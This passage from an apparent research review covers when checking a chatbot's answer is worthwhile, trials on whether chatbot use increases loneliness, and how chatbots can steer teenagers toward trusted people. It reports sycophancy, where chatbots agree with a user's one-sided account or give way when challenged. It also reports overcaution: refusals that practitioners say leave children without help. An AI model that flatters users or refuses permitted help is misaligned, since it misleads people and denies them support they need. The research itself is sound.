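Suppose a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, and a check takes 3 minutes and catches 80% of errors. A student asks for a date for history homework, and a wrong date would take 10 minutes to correct. The expected saving from a check is 0.02 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.16 minutes, or about ten seconds, which is much less than the 3 minutes the check takes. Now suppose the student asks how much of a medicine to take, and a wrong dose would do harm equivalent to losing 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.8 × 5,000 = 80 minutes, so the check is well worth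 making.

These numbers are invented, and measuring illness and homework in the same units is crude. But the loss is 500 times as large in one case as in the other, so the conclusion would hold even if some of the guesses were very wrong.

With the same *p*, *d* and *c*, a check breaks even when an uncaught error would waste 187.5 minutes, or just over three hours. An error on most homework questions would waste far less. A fixed notice under every answer, like the one under Claude's chats, is poorly targeted because it gives the same warning for the history date and the medicine dose.

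The notice becomes less well targeted as models improve. At an error rate of 2%, a user who always obeyed it would spend about three hours checking for each error caught. At 0.2%, it would take about 31 hours. Hardly anyone would keep that up, and a user who has learned to ignore the notice on history dates will probably ignore it on medicine too. But the medicine check would still be worthwhile, because it would take 3 minutes and save an expected 8 minutes. With better models, fewer answers are worth checking, so it becomes more important for a prompt to pick out the right ones.

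The burden of a check also depends on when it comes. *Relying on LLMs* (2026) includes five computer science students who had used chatbots to solve course quizzes. Near a deadline, four copied the answers and did not go back to them. With enough time, all five preferred to understand the reasoning, partly so they could catch errors. Five students can't establish how common this is, but it is easy to understand why someone with ten minutes left before a deadline wouldn't want to spend three of them checking a date.

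The formula leaves out the risk of rejecting a correct answer. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of quiz-solving with ChatGPT, students ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly in 14.6% of attempts, but followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in only about 4%. A warning that only made those students more suspicious could have lowered their scores. A good prompt should help users tell right answers from wrong ones rather than reduce their trust in all answers.

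It also leaves out what a student learns by checking. Looking up an unimportant date may be good practice for checking something that matters, but that justifies an occasional exercise rather than a permanent notice.

### Five ways to prompt a check

A prompt can also make a check easier or more effective. The five common forms affect different parts of the calculation.

| Form | Example | Effect |
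|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes." | Changes nothing in the calculation, and the user has to guess where the risk lies |
| Linked source | A link to the part of the medicine leaflet that gives the dose | Lowers *c* |
| Marked uncertainty | "I'm sure of the year but not the month." | Helps the user estimate *p* |
| Request to try first | "What do you get before I show you my answer?" | Raises *d*, at the cost of more time |
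| Suggestion to ask a teacher | "Ask your chemistry teacher about the second step." | Raises *d* for subtle errors, but may mean waiting until tomorrow |

The evidence on general disclaimers is indirect but discouraging. Puppart and Aru randomly assigned some of their students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it properly. The text did not reduce their acceptance of wrong suggestions. A one-line disclaimer at the bottom of the screen contains much less information, so it is unlikely to do better. The participants were in their last year of school, so the result may not apply to much younger children, but there is no obvious reason why a 12-year-old would respond more to a disclaimer.

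Linked sources are useful only if the user opens them, but their presence alone can be reassuring. Dangol and colleagues describe research in which students believed that scientific papers invented by an AI were real because the titles and dates sounded plausible. Qiu and colleagues cite a large study of AI search in which citations were among the features that significantly affected trust, and they note that research in this field has relied almost entirely on adults. If links increase trust in right and wrong answers equally, they could increase overreliance.

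If a chatbot selects the web page used to check its answer, it may select one that repeats its mistake. A student's own textbook or the official leaflet for a medicine avoids this problem. One high-school student in Ozturk and colleagues' workshops similarly suggested giving a physics chatbot the course textbooks so that it would draw on them directly.

Marking uncertainty has the most direct support. Ozturk and colleagues cite an experiment by Tiffany Li and co-workers in which people adopted incorrect answers less often when a teaching chatbot expressed uncertainty. They describe the participants only as "learners", so children may not react the same way. The younger students in their own workshops treated confidence as a sign of quality, and might take expressions of doubt as a sign of a bad chatbot. The chatbot also needs to express doubt about the answers most likely to be wrong, because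 doubt about some answers may lead users to trust the others more, including any that are wrong.

Admitting a mistake can also backfire. In Flanagan and colleagues' game, some partners apologised after each wrong answer. Six- and seven-year-olds trusted an apologetic robot more than an apologetic human, even though both kept giving wrong answers. Chatbots apologise readily when a user objects, and a child could take the apology as a promise to do better.

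Asking users to try first gives them an answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's. The children with the grid puzzles caught GPT-4o's errors this way, though without a comparison group we can't tell how much trying first mattered. ChatGPT's Study Mode, which gives hints before answers, could work similarly. But the method suits only questions the user has some chance of answering. Nobody who asks about a medicine dose, for example, should have to guess it first. The method can also drive users away. Two students in *Relying on LLMs* said they would switch to another model if the chatbot refused to help with a quiz.

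A teacher can catch errors that a student would never think to look up, such as a plausible but invalid step in a proof. The university students tended to miss errors of this kind. No study appears to have tested whether a chatbot's suggestion leads students to ask a teacher or to reject more wrong answers. Haber and colleagues' findings suggest that very young children might prefer to ask the machine again, though six-year-olds were more drawn to the teacher than four-year-olds were.

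For factual questions with serious consequences, the most promising design combines two of these forms. The chatbot would mark the doubtful claim and link to the passage in an official source that confirms or refutes it. The user would then know what to check and could do it in seconds, so checking would be worthwhile even to avoid much smaller losses. If checking the medicine leaflet took 20 seconds instead of 3 minutes, the break-even loss at a 2% error rate would fall from about three hours to 21 minutes.

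### Lessons in checking

Schools can teach things that take too long to explain in a prompt. Clerc and colleagues tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students learned how chatbots produce text and why they fail, then practised predicting whether a question would get a good answer, judging the reply and trying again. Two days later, these students and others who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested question to ask the chatbot. Half of these questions left out important information and so tended to produce poor answers.

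| Behaviour | Workshop (76 students) | No workshop (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor suggested question | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Followed up after using one | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The workshop students also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored slightly higher on the problems. These results are encouraging for two hours of teaching, but the school assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random. The analysis also left out 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were less keen than their classmates, the workshop group would look better than it should.

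The contrast with Puppart and Aru's text may mean that practice helps students when reading doesn't. But the two studies also differ in other ways. Puppart and Aru assigned students at random and measured whether they accepted wrong answers, whereas Clerc and colleagues mostly measured how students handled incomplete ones. Clerc and colleagues also excluded checks against outside sources from both the workshop and the test. A follow-up question to the same chatbot may produce a fuller answer, but it isn't an external check.

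*If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes a primary-school programme that taught external checks. Children designed talking toys that ran on a language model, and teachers could make the toys give factual errors on purpose. In one lesson, the children had to check a toy's answers against a text they were reading. This is a sensible exercise for the age group because the source is already on the desk and the teacher knows there is an error to find. A child using a chatbot at home has neither a source at hand nor a teacher who knows about the error. To find out whether the habit lasts, researchers would need to measure how often children check a toy or chatbot some weeks later without being told to.

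After Ozturk and colleagues' workshops, middle-school and high-school students rated their awareness of AI errors more highly, on a questionnaire that included a statement about regularly fact-checking AI. These self-reports can't establish whether the workshops led students to check more answers, because there was no control group and saying that one checks facts is easier than checking them. Some students who had learned that a confident chatbot can be wrong still set their own chatbots to sound as confident as possible.

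Some evidence from other settings suggests that teaching can improve children's judgement of sources. In the field experiment with strangers, lessons about child trafficking made 3- to 6-year-olds more selective about whom they trusted. But those lessons dealt with one recognisable danger, while a chatbot's errors can occur in any subject.

### When the question is about people

The 14-year-old in the first example can't learn from a textbook or a chatbot whether a friend is being possessive or feels left out. The chatbot has only the 14-year-old's account, so its general advice about jealousy may be excellent and still be wrong about this friend. Better models will make fewer errors about dates and doses, but they will still lack the friend's account. In the formula, *p* can therefore stay high for personal questions even as it falls for factual ones.

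Sycophancy makes this worse. If the 14-year-old describes the friend as controlling, a chatbot that tends to agree will base its advice on that description, and the teenager may take the reply as independent confirmation. Asking again doesn't help much, because the chatbot still has only the same account. A second chatbot is a more independent source on a question of fact, but here its agreement would add little because its answer would rely on the same one-sided story.

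Users may not notice when this happens. The university students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* had trouble telling whether a chatbot had corrected a mistake or was merely agreeing with them. A high-school student in Ozturk and colleagues' workshops adjusted a chatbot's assertiveness and found that it stubbornly defended its errors at a high setting but gave way at a medium setting when the student pointed out a mistake. The student preferred the medium setting, but a chatbot that gives way too easily will also do so when the user is mistaken. A textbook can show which of them is right about a physics problem, but there is no similar source to check for a quarrel between friends.

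The outside source for a personal question is therefore a person who knows the situation. A classmate who saw the quarrel can supply facts that the 14-year-old left out or never knew. An older sister who has known both friends for years may remember that the same thing happened last summer, and who started it. These people have their own biases, and a parent may side with their child as readily as any chatbot. But they have information from outside the conversation, so the most useful person to ask is one who also knows the friend and is willing to disagree.

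Asking a classmate to check a chatbot's answer about a quarrel with a friend is more embarrassing than time-consuming. A teenager can look up a historical date without anyone knowing, but asking about the quarrel means admitting that it happened and perhaps hearing that the friend was partly right.

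## Whether chatbot use replaces human contact

A 14-year-old who is too embarrassed to ask a classmate about a quarrel can talk it over with a chatbot instead. Doing this once does little harm, but human-contact prompts respond to the worry that it will become a habit and leave young people with less human company than they would otherwise have.

This worry combines three claims:

- Lonely people turn to chatbots.
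- Using chatbots makes people lonelier.
- Using chatbots reduces the time people spend with each other.

Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, and chatbot use may replace time with other people. Each can be true without the others. A lonely widower who chats with ChatGPT instead of watching television doesn't lose any time with other people. A student who asks ChatGPT for help instead of asking a roommate may see less of the roommate without feeling lonely. If lonely teenagers turn to chatbots but the chatbots neither deepen their loneliness nor reduce their time with other people, default prompts that persuade them to chat less would remove a comfort and leave them as lonely as before.

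### How to test each claim

CRÉDOC, a French research institute, found that 40% of people who use AI for emotional or social purposes always or often feel alone, compared with 18% of everyone else. Loneliness may lead people to chatbots, chatbots may make them lonely, or something else, such as a move to a new city, may cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. A survey that questions people only once can't show which explanation is right.

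Researchers can survey the same people several times to see whether those who become lonelier go on to use chatbots more. They need an experiment to find out whether chatbots make people lonelier, with people randomly assigned to use one or not. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from what the researchers asked each group to do.

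Testing whether chatbots reduce time with people requires the same kind of experiment, plus a measure of social contact, such as how often participants eat alone or meet friends. A loneliness questionnaire is not enough, because people can feel less lonely while seeing fewer people. Chatbots could also replace people as confidants, so a full test would record whom participants confide in. The trials so far have mostly measured loneliness and time.

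### Adding a chatbot to people's lives

The largest trial is French. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their adult participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The chatbot group found the conversations pleasant, but by the end they were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

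These effects may be real but small. According to the researchers' plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the trial could detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations, assuming 8,000 people finished. An increase of that size would move an average person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of loneliness, which hardly anyone would notice in their own life.

The plan also describes how the harm might occur. Daily conversations about personal matters could encourage people to brood on problems instead of solving them. A chatbot that takes the user's side in a conflict could strengthen a grievance and make the relationship harder to repair. The 14-year-old, for example, might spend an evening going over the friend's jealousy with an agreeable chatbot and then feel less like calling the friend.

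But the trial can't show how much of the harm came from AI. The researchers asked participants to discuss their experiences, feelings, goals and concerns every day for four weeks, and writing about the same things in a diary might also have made them brood more. Some participants may have found the conversations a chore, unlike people who choose to confide in a chatbot.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) asked 981 adults with an average age of 39.9 to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. After adjustment for time spent chatting, people given personal topics ended up very slightly lonelier than those with a free choice (β = 0.03), but less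 emotionally dependent on the chatbot, meaning they felt less need for it and less distress without it (β = −0.06).

Across all nine combinations, both loneliness and time with other people fell slightly over the month. Chatbots may have comforted people while replacing human company. But every participant used a chatbot, so the changes could also have had other causes, such as holidays or the season.

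Participants who spent longer with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But they chose how long to talk, so a bad week could have caused both the long chats and the loneliness. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the trial provides little evidence about teenagers who talk to a chatbot for hours.

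In a third trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people aged 18 to 72 to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships.

This doesn't contradict the French result. By the calculation in the French plan, a trial with 183 people can reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, more than six times the size the French trial could detect. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would help, but probably not enough to detect an effect as small as the French trial could.

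Replika may have affected some participants more than others. Participants who wanted company more strongly tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported a bigger impact on their relationships with family and friends. The measure of impact combined good and bad effects, so a big impact could mean closer relationships or more distant ones.

### A chatbot against a stranger

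UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes the trial with participants closest in age to teenagers. Researchers assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a first-year student they did not know. Others chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

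Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). It fell by about 2% both among those who used the chatbot and among those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal, though the chatbot improved students' mood more than the journal did.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners. But students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person, and the lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that having a chance to support someone else may be what reduces loneliness. If so, a more caring chatbot still would not reduce loneliness as much as a peer does. This is plausible, but the students who texted a peer also gained a new acquaintance at their university, and the trial can't separate the effect of that from the effect of giving support.

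The result suggests that a student would lose something by texting Sam instead of a classmate. Students who would otherwise have texted nobody would lose nothing, and might feel a bit better that evening. The researchers stress that the result does not show that chatbots harm people or make them lonelier.

### Taking the chatbot away

The best causal evidence on whether chatbots displace human contact comes from an experiment in which people gave up AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 US ChatGPT users who spent at least 15 minutes a day with it. They blocked access to more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Both groups had agreed to a block, so they were more comparable than if one had carried on as normal.

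Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 46th percentile. People in this group also reported more in-person contact with others (0.18) and more social support (0.10). The difference in hours spent socialising was not statistically significant on average, though it grew over the two weeks.

Most of these people did not use ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. In written comments about the two weeks, 7.7% said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would normally get from AI, and 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. Another 42.3% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

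This finding matters for teenagers because many more of them use chatbots for schoolwork than for emotional support. A teenager who asks ChatGPT to explain a chemistry problem might otherwise have called a classmate and gone on to talk about other things. Neither of them would have thought of the call as seeking company, and a default prompt that appears only when users talk about their feelings would not address the loss of that conversation.

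Participants in the trial knew which group they were in and reported their own social lives, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. All had accepted an offer of $40 a week to stop using AI, which people who depend heavily on it might have refused. Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the block ended, but only 442 people answered the follow-up survey.

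### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears once we look at what each trial compared.

| Trial | Groups | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | A daily personal conversation with AI, or life as usual | The effect of adding the conversation, including the time it takes |
| Fang and colleagues | Nine ways of using ChatGPT | Whether one way is better than another, but not whether ChatGPT is better than nothing |
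| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | The effect of talking to a chatbot, apart from the time it takes |
| UBC Psychology | A chatbot, a peer or a journal | Whether a chatbot can do what a person does |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | The effect of removing AI from people who are used to it |

The word games took at least ten minutes a day on a device, as Replika did. If each group spent ten fewer minutes with other people as a result, the trial would find no difference between them, so it could not have detected this kind of displacement. The French control group had no such task, so any time with friends lost to the chatbot would show up in the comparison.

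The trials also gave people different things to talk about. The French participants discussed personal matters, and personal topics also led to slightly more loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial. This fits the idea that brooding causes some of the harm. Brooding can't explain the result of taking AI away, since the people in that trial mostly used it for practical tasks. Personal use may harm people by making them dwell on their troubles, while practical use may harm them by removing reasons to ask someone for help.

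The trials suggest that regular chatbot use makes adults slightly lonelier and slightly reduces their contact with people. The evidence is moderate because it depends mainly on two trials that used self-reports, one adding AI and the other removing it. The average effect is small, but none of the trials can rule out a large effect in a few people.

### Following people for a year

Longer studies give a better idea of who turns to chatbots, but experiments are better at establishing causes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a study in which psychologists Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who used them more for company felt more isolated four months later.

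The study also measured social connection, a more stable trait. People who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant decline in connection. Both measures therefore support the claim that lonely people turn to chatbots, but only one supports the claim that chatbots make people lonelier.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026), a panel study, examined time with people directly. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person (β between −0.14 and −0.17, depending on the measure of involvement). Those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing.

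Although Character.AI has been popular with teenagers, everyone in the sample was an adult in the United States, and the median age at the second survey was 26. The researchers measured time with people only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether involvement with chatbots came before or after the loss of company. Someone whose friends moved away in the spring and who then began talking to a character every night would fit the pattern as well as someone who neglected their friends for the character.

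### What is known about adolescents

For adolescents, the evidence mostly concerns who is drawn to chatbots. Kim and colleagues found that 11- to 15-year-olds who preferred the warm chatbot tended to have poorer relationships and more distress. This link does not depend on an unusually troubled sample, because the average family and peer scores were close to the norm.

The experiment can't show whether a warm chatbot replaces human contact, but its transcripts show that warmth need not compete with it. The warm chatbot promised to be there "anytime," which could encourage a child to keep returning. But both the warm and the informational chatbot encouraged the student to tell the group how they felt, and in both versions the student decided to try speaking to the group the next day. A company could drop the promise and keep the kindness and the advice.

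A longitudinal study of Chinese adolescents comes closer to showing the direction of influence. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), reports that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI in the study, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Two motives for using AI, escaping from feelings and connecting socially, partly explained the link.

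This is good evidence that distress comes first for some adolescents, and it counts against the assumption that dependence on AI then makes the distress worse. It doesn't settle whether chatbots displace human contact, because anxiety and depression don't measure how much contact someone has. An adolescent could stop confiding in friends without becoming more anxious by the next survey. Folk and Dunn found that isolation and chatbot use for companionship influenced each other among adults, but these are different measures, so the two studies may not conflict.

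Some adolescents turn to a chatbot because the people around them treat them badly. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found stronger dependence on AI among adolescents who had suffered emotional abuse. The study collected data only once and did not measure loneliness or social support, so it can't explain the link. If these adolescents are looking for a listener who won't hurt them, the chatbot may be replacing very little human contact that was good for them.

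The broadest survey of young people, by the polling company Gallup and a research centre at Boston Children's Hospital, covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

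These figures imply that at least about four in five young people who use AI companions have a strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the roughly 7% without such a friendship used a companion, the other 26 percentage points of users must have one. The figures don't show whether companion users see these friends less often than they used to.

In a Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness led to the use, the use affected their social lives, or something else explains both. Young people's own opinions may be a poor guide to these effects. In the survey, those who scrolled through online content when lonely found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. A chatbot could also feel as helpful as company, regardless of how it affects loneliness over a year.

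Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports on another survey, of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. Half (51%) found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 68% for friends, 61% for parents, 49% for healthcare professionals and 37% for psychologists. Chatbots may therefore be more likely to delay a visit to a professional than to end a friendship, though the survey asked what people found easy, not what they did.

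### What chatbots can give

The strongest evidence for chatbots is about immediate relief from loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbots that treated users differently. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend*, a useless chatbot had no effect on loneliness and a helpful but unempathetic one had a small effect. People felt significantly less lonely after a single 15-minute conversation with a helpful, friendly and empathetic chatbot, and talking to another person helped about as much. People also felt less lonely when they had such a conversation every day for a week.

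Passing the time doesn't fully explain this effect, since the useless chatbot passed the time too. The effect also need not conflict with the students' experience of Sam, because a chatbot may make each evening easier without changing how lonely someone is after two weeks. That relief is worth having for a teenager who can't sleep after a quarrel with a friend, but it becomes a problem if it removes the urge to call the friend the next day.

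Chatbots can also help people have conversations they are avoiding. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, and the rest talked to AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Because both groups used AI, the benefit came from the rehearsal rather than from just chatting with AI beforehand.

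Dunn thinks the main benefit of using the chatbot is working out how to begin a conversation. The chatbot's cheerfulness did not appear to make the real conversations disappointing, even when they went differently. The 14-year-old could use a chatbot in the same way, to plan how to start a conversation with the jealous friend. This use leads to more human contact, and a default that treated every conversation about feelings as a warning sign would discourage it.

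The case for chatbots is strongest for people who have nobody to ask. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but should not replace better food. Osmonbekov reports that participants in a New York pilot programme with nearly 1,000 older adults said they felt less lonely. The paper on the student trial suggests that chatbots might help isolated people more than students, who have plenty of chances to meet others. Dunn says that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help the severely lonely.

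An isolated 14-year-old, unlike an isolated 80-year-old, usually has a school full of people of the same age and is still learning how to get on with them. Comfort that would clearly help the older person could leave the teenager with less practice at this. But a teenager who is bullied by classmates, or whose parents are abusive, may have nobody to turn to right away. Many young people who take mental health questions to chatbots tell nobody about it, and without a chatbot, some of them might not raise those questions at all.

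### From adults to minors

None of these trials was designed to study people under 18, so applying their results to minors requires judgement. The claim that lonely people turn to chatbots is the most likely to hold for minors, because studies of adolescents support it directly. The claims about loneliness and reduced human contact are much less certain, and the adult results could overstate or understate the effects on minors.

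The trials in adults may overstate how much time with other people young teenagers lose to chatbots. An adult who lives alone can skip dinner with friends to talk to a chatbot, but a 14-year-old has to go to school, probably eats with family and may have a parent who takes the phone away at ten. Much of a young teenager's contact with people is not optional. A 17-year-old with a bedroom, a phone and free evenings is closer to the adults in the trials.

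Results from adults may understate what teenagers lose when they confide in a chatbot instead of a person. A teenager can eat dinner with the family every night and tell them nothing, having already told the chatbot, and a count of dinners eaten alone would not capture this. Teenagers are also more likely than adults to have parents and teachers who could act on what they hear, for example by speaking to the school about bullying, so they may lose more by telling only a chatbot.

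The trials are also too short to test Neugnot-Cerioli's concern that chatbots spare teenagers the quarrels and embarrassment they learn from. Even if a four-week trial enrolled teenagers, it would miss a loss of skill that showed only at 20. Adults have already had most of that social practice, so testing them could understate the harm. It could also understate the benefits, because rehearsing a hard conversation could help a beginner more than someone who has had hundreds.

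For minors, then, the likelier danger is that they tell a chatbot things they should have told a parent or friend, not that they spend less time with those people. This is an inference that a trial could test. Asking teenagers to confide in a chatbot every day would be hard to justify after the French results, but asking volunteers to do without one for two weeks, with their parents' consent, carries less risk. Researchers would need to make sure that nobody lost their only source of support. They could then ask the teenagers and their parents who had helped with homework and who, if anyone, had heard about the worst part of the week.

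## How a chatbot directs a young person to someone who can help

A human-contact prompt is meant to encourage a teenager who has told only a chatbot about a serious problem to tell a parent or friend too. The shortest version is "talk to someone you trust". A fuller version has five steps: the chatbot notices that the user needs to talk to someone, asks about the situation, suggests a suitable person, helps the user start that conversation, and responds if the user says no. Researchers have tested chatbots on most of these steps with simulated teenagers, but nobody has measured how often real teenagers go on to speak to anyone.

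### A request for a best friend

The steps are easiest to see in a low-risk case. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, a Microsoft Research study, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US social workers, educators, therapists, psychologists and other practitioners who work with young people in difficult situations. Each practitioner saw two or three messages from invented children, with two chatbot replies to each. Most of the study's 12 messages involved serious trouble, such as abuse or hunger. In the mildest, a young person whose friends now go to different schools finds them distant, says chatting with the AI is easier, and asks it to be "like my bff" (best friend forever).

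The replies below are invented, and they assume that the user mentions a friend called Maya when asked.

| Step | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the need | "Of course I'll be your bff! What shall we talk about?" | "I'm an AI, so I can't be a best friend, but I can help with this. It sounds as if you miss them." |
| Ask about the situation | "Here are eight ways to reconnect with old friends." | "Is it all of them, or is there one you still feel close to?" |
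| Name a suitable person | "Please speak to a parent or another trusted adult." | "Maya still answers you, so she might be the one to try first." |
| Help start the conversation | "Reach out and share your feelings with her." | "You could just send: 'lunch is weird without you. free on saturday?'" |
| Respond to a no | "No problem, you can always talk to me instead." | "That's fine. Are you worried she won't answer, or is it something else?" |

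A chatbot should send the five better replies as separate messages, because combining them would produce the kind of long answer that the practitioners disliked. One practitioner pointed out that some young people only want someone to hear them out, so it may also be right to stop after the second step.

### Noticing and asking

The teenager who wants a best friend says openly what is wrong, but in another of Cha and colleagues' scenarios, a 14-year-old with little money only asks what to buy a boyfriend for his 33rd birthday. One chatbot responded to the age gap, while the other just helped with the present. A filter for forbidden content would pass the second reply because gift ideas are harmless in themselves, but the practitioners thought the reply left the child in danger.

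Warning signs are harder to spot when they are scattered over several messages. Common Sense Media (2025) tested chatbots as mental health support and found that they missed these "breadcrumbs".

People also disagree about how much evidence of trouble should set off a prompt. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, showed parents and experts in developmental psychology real Character.AI conversations with users aged 13 to 21. The parents tended to treat a single worrying remark as high risk, whereas the experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or prolonged dependence. The experts' approach seems better for a remark about distant friends. One such message calls for some sympathy, but the same message every night for a month suggests that the chatbot has replaced the friends. A chatbot can recognise that pattern only if it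 has access to earlier conversations, which reduces the user's privacy. Waiting for a pattern would be reckless if a user made a direct statement about suicide.

Chatbots often skip the second step. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, researchers posed as teenagers and asked two chatbots about eating, weight and appearance. The study describes the replies as friendly but formulaic. The chatbots usually gave a list of advice and did not ask for any context. Most of Cha and colleagues' practitioners wanted chatbots to ask questions before giving advice, and one was struck by the chatbots' "sense of urgency" to tell students what to do.

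Questions have drawbacks too. They delay the advice, so when the user is in immediate danger, the crisis referral has to come first. They also lead users to disclose personal information, and one practitioner disliked a chatbot asking where the child lived. Another suggested avoiding this by having the chatbot say what is available at each age and let the user pick, instead of asking for their age.

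### Choosing the person and the words

OpenAI's instructions for teen accounts specify a parent or guardian as the person to turn to. This is sensible for most worries of most teenagers, but the practitioners gave several examples where it could do harm. One chatbot advised a 12-year-old with little food at home to talk to a parent. A practitioner objected that if the food is missing because of the parent's addiction, the child would be telling that parent that they are failing. Another practitioner warned that telling parents about a teenage pregnancy could be life-threatening in some communities.

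The practitioners did not agree on every case. In one scenario, one thought that sending the child to their mother could be very dangerous, while another endorsed that advice. If two professionals can disagree about the same message, a chatbot can't reliably tell from one message whether a parent is safe. It could ask, "Is there an adult at home you'd feel OK telling?" and suggest a school counsellor or relative if the answer is no. This adds one message, which is a short delay except in an emergency.

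The order of the suggestions matters because young readers may not read the whole reply. One practitioner expected them to stop after the first paragraph, and another wanted the list to start with the person who could help most easily, such as a school counsellor. A practitioner also praised a reply for suggesting several people to talk to, since frightened children may be unable to think of anyone. Listing two or three people, with the easiest to reach first, would meet both concerns.

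Accurate wording can still put a child off. One practitioner thought the 14-year-old with the 33-year-old boyfriend would probably not call a "national sexual assault" helpline, because the name implies violence and the child may not see the relationship that way. Other children might stop reading at the word "abuse". School staff are mandatory reporters, which means the law requires them to report suspected abuse. A practitioner said that a warning about this would be true but likely to scare a child out of seeking help.

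The last example is the hardest, because leaving out the warning can also do harm. A student who confides in a teacher, and only then learns that the teacher must report it, may feel tricked and confide in nobody the next time. OpenAI's principles for under-18s also call for transparency about what teenagers can expect. A chatbot could suggest that the student first ask the teacher what stays private. The student would then learn about the duty to report from someone who can explain it, before saying anything that triggers it.

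Helping the user start the conversation has better experimental support than the other steps, though the evidence comes only from adults. In Dunn's experiment on difficult conversations, people who used AI to prepare were more likely to go through with them. One of Cha and colleagues' practitioners said that asking for help is "terrifying" to young people, so an opening line may help them more than another reason to talk.

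### When the chatbot refuses

The practitioners often saw a refusal to answer as harmful, though many safety tests count it as a safe result. One explained that when a child who has always heard that there is nobody to lean on finally asks for support and gets none, the child learns again that asking is pointless. Another called it irresponsible to leave a child with no follow-up. They preferred replies like the one to the 12-year-old who asked how to take food from a shop. It explained that this is shoplifting and can have serious consequences, then offered other ways to get food.

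Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, argue that refusals and bare crisis referrals may lower a company's legal exposure without helping the user. They want the chatbot to offer a short, structured exercise that researchers have tested, outside the open-ended chat. Both have a stake in this approach. Morris runs Koko, a company with paid partnerships with OpenAI and Character.AI, and Schleider advises it unpaid. They also worked on some of the research they cite.

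The parents and experts in Yu and colleagues' study similarly preferred "soft stops" to abrupt refusals. A chatbot can decline one request and stay in the conversation, as the better version in the table does when it turns down the role of best friend. One of Cha and colleagues' practitioners warned that a harsh reminder like "I'm not your friend, go away" could make a young person more anxious.

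All of this is professional opinion about what children would do. Most of the practitioners judged only single replies from mid-2025 chatbots, and no real child took part in the conversations. Their objections are still a good guide to what to test, because they have watched children accept and reject help.

### Tests with simulated teenagers

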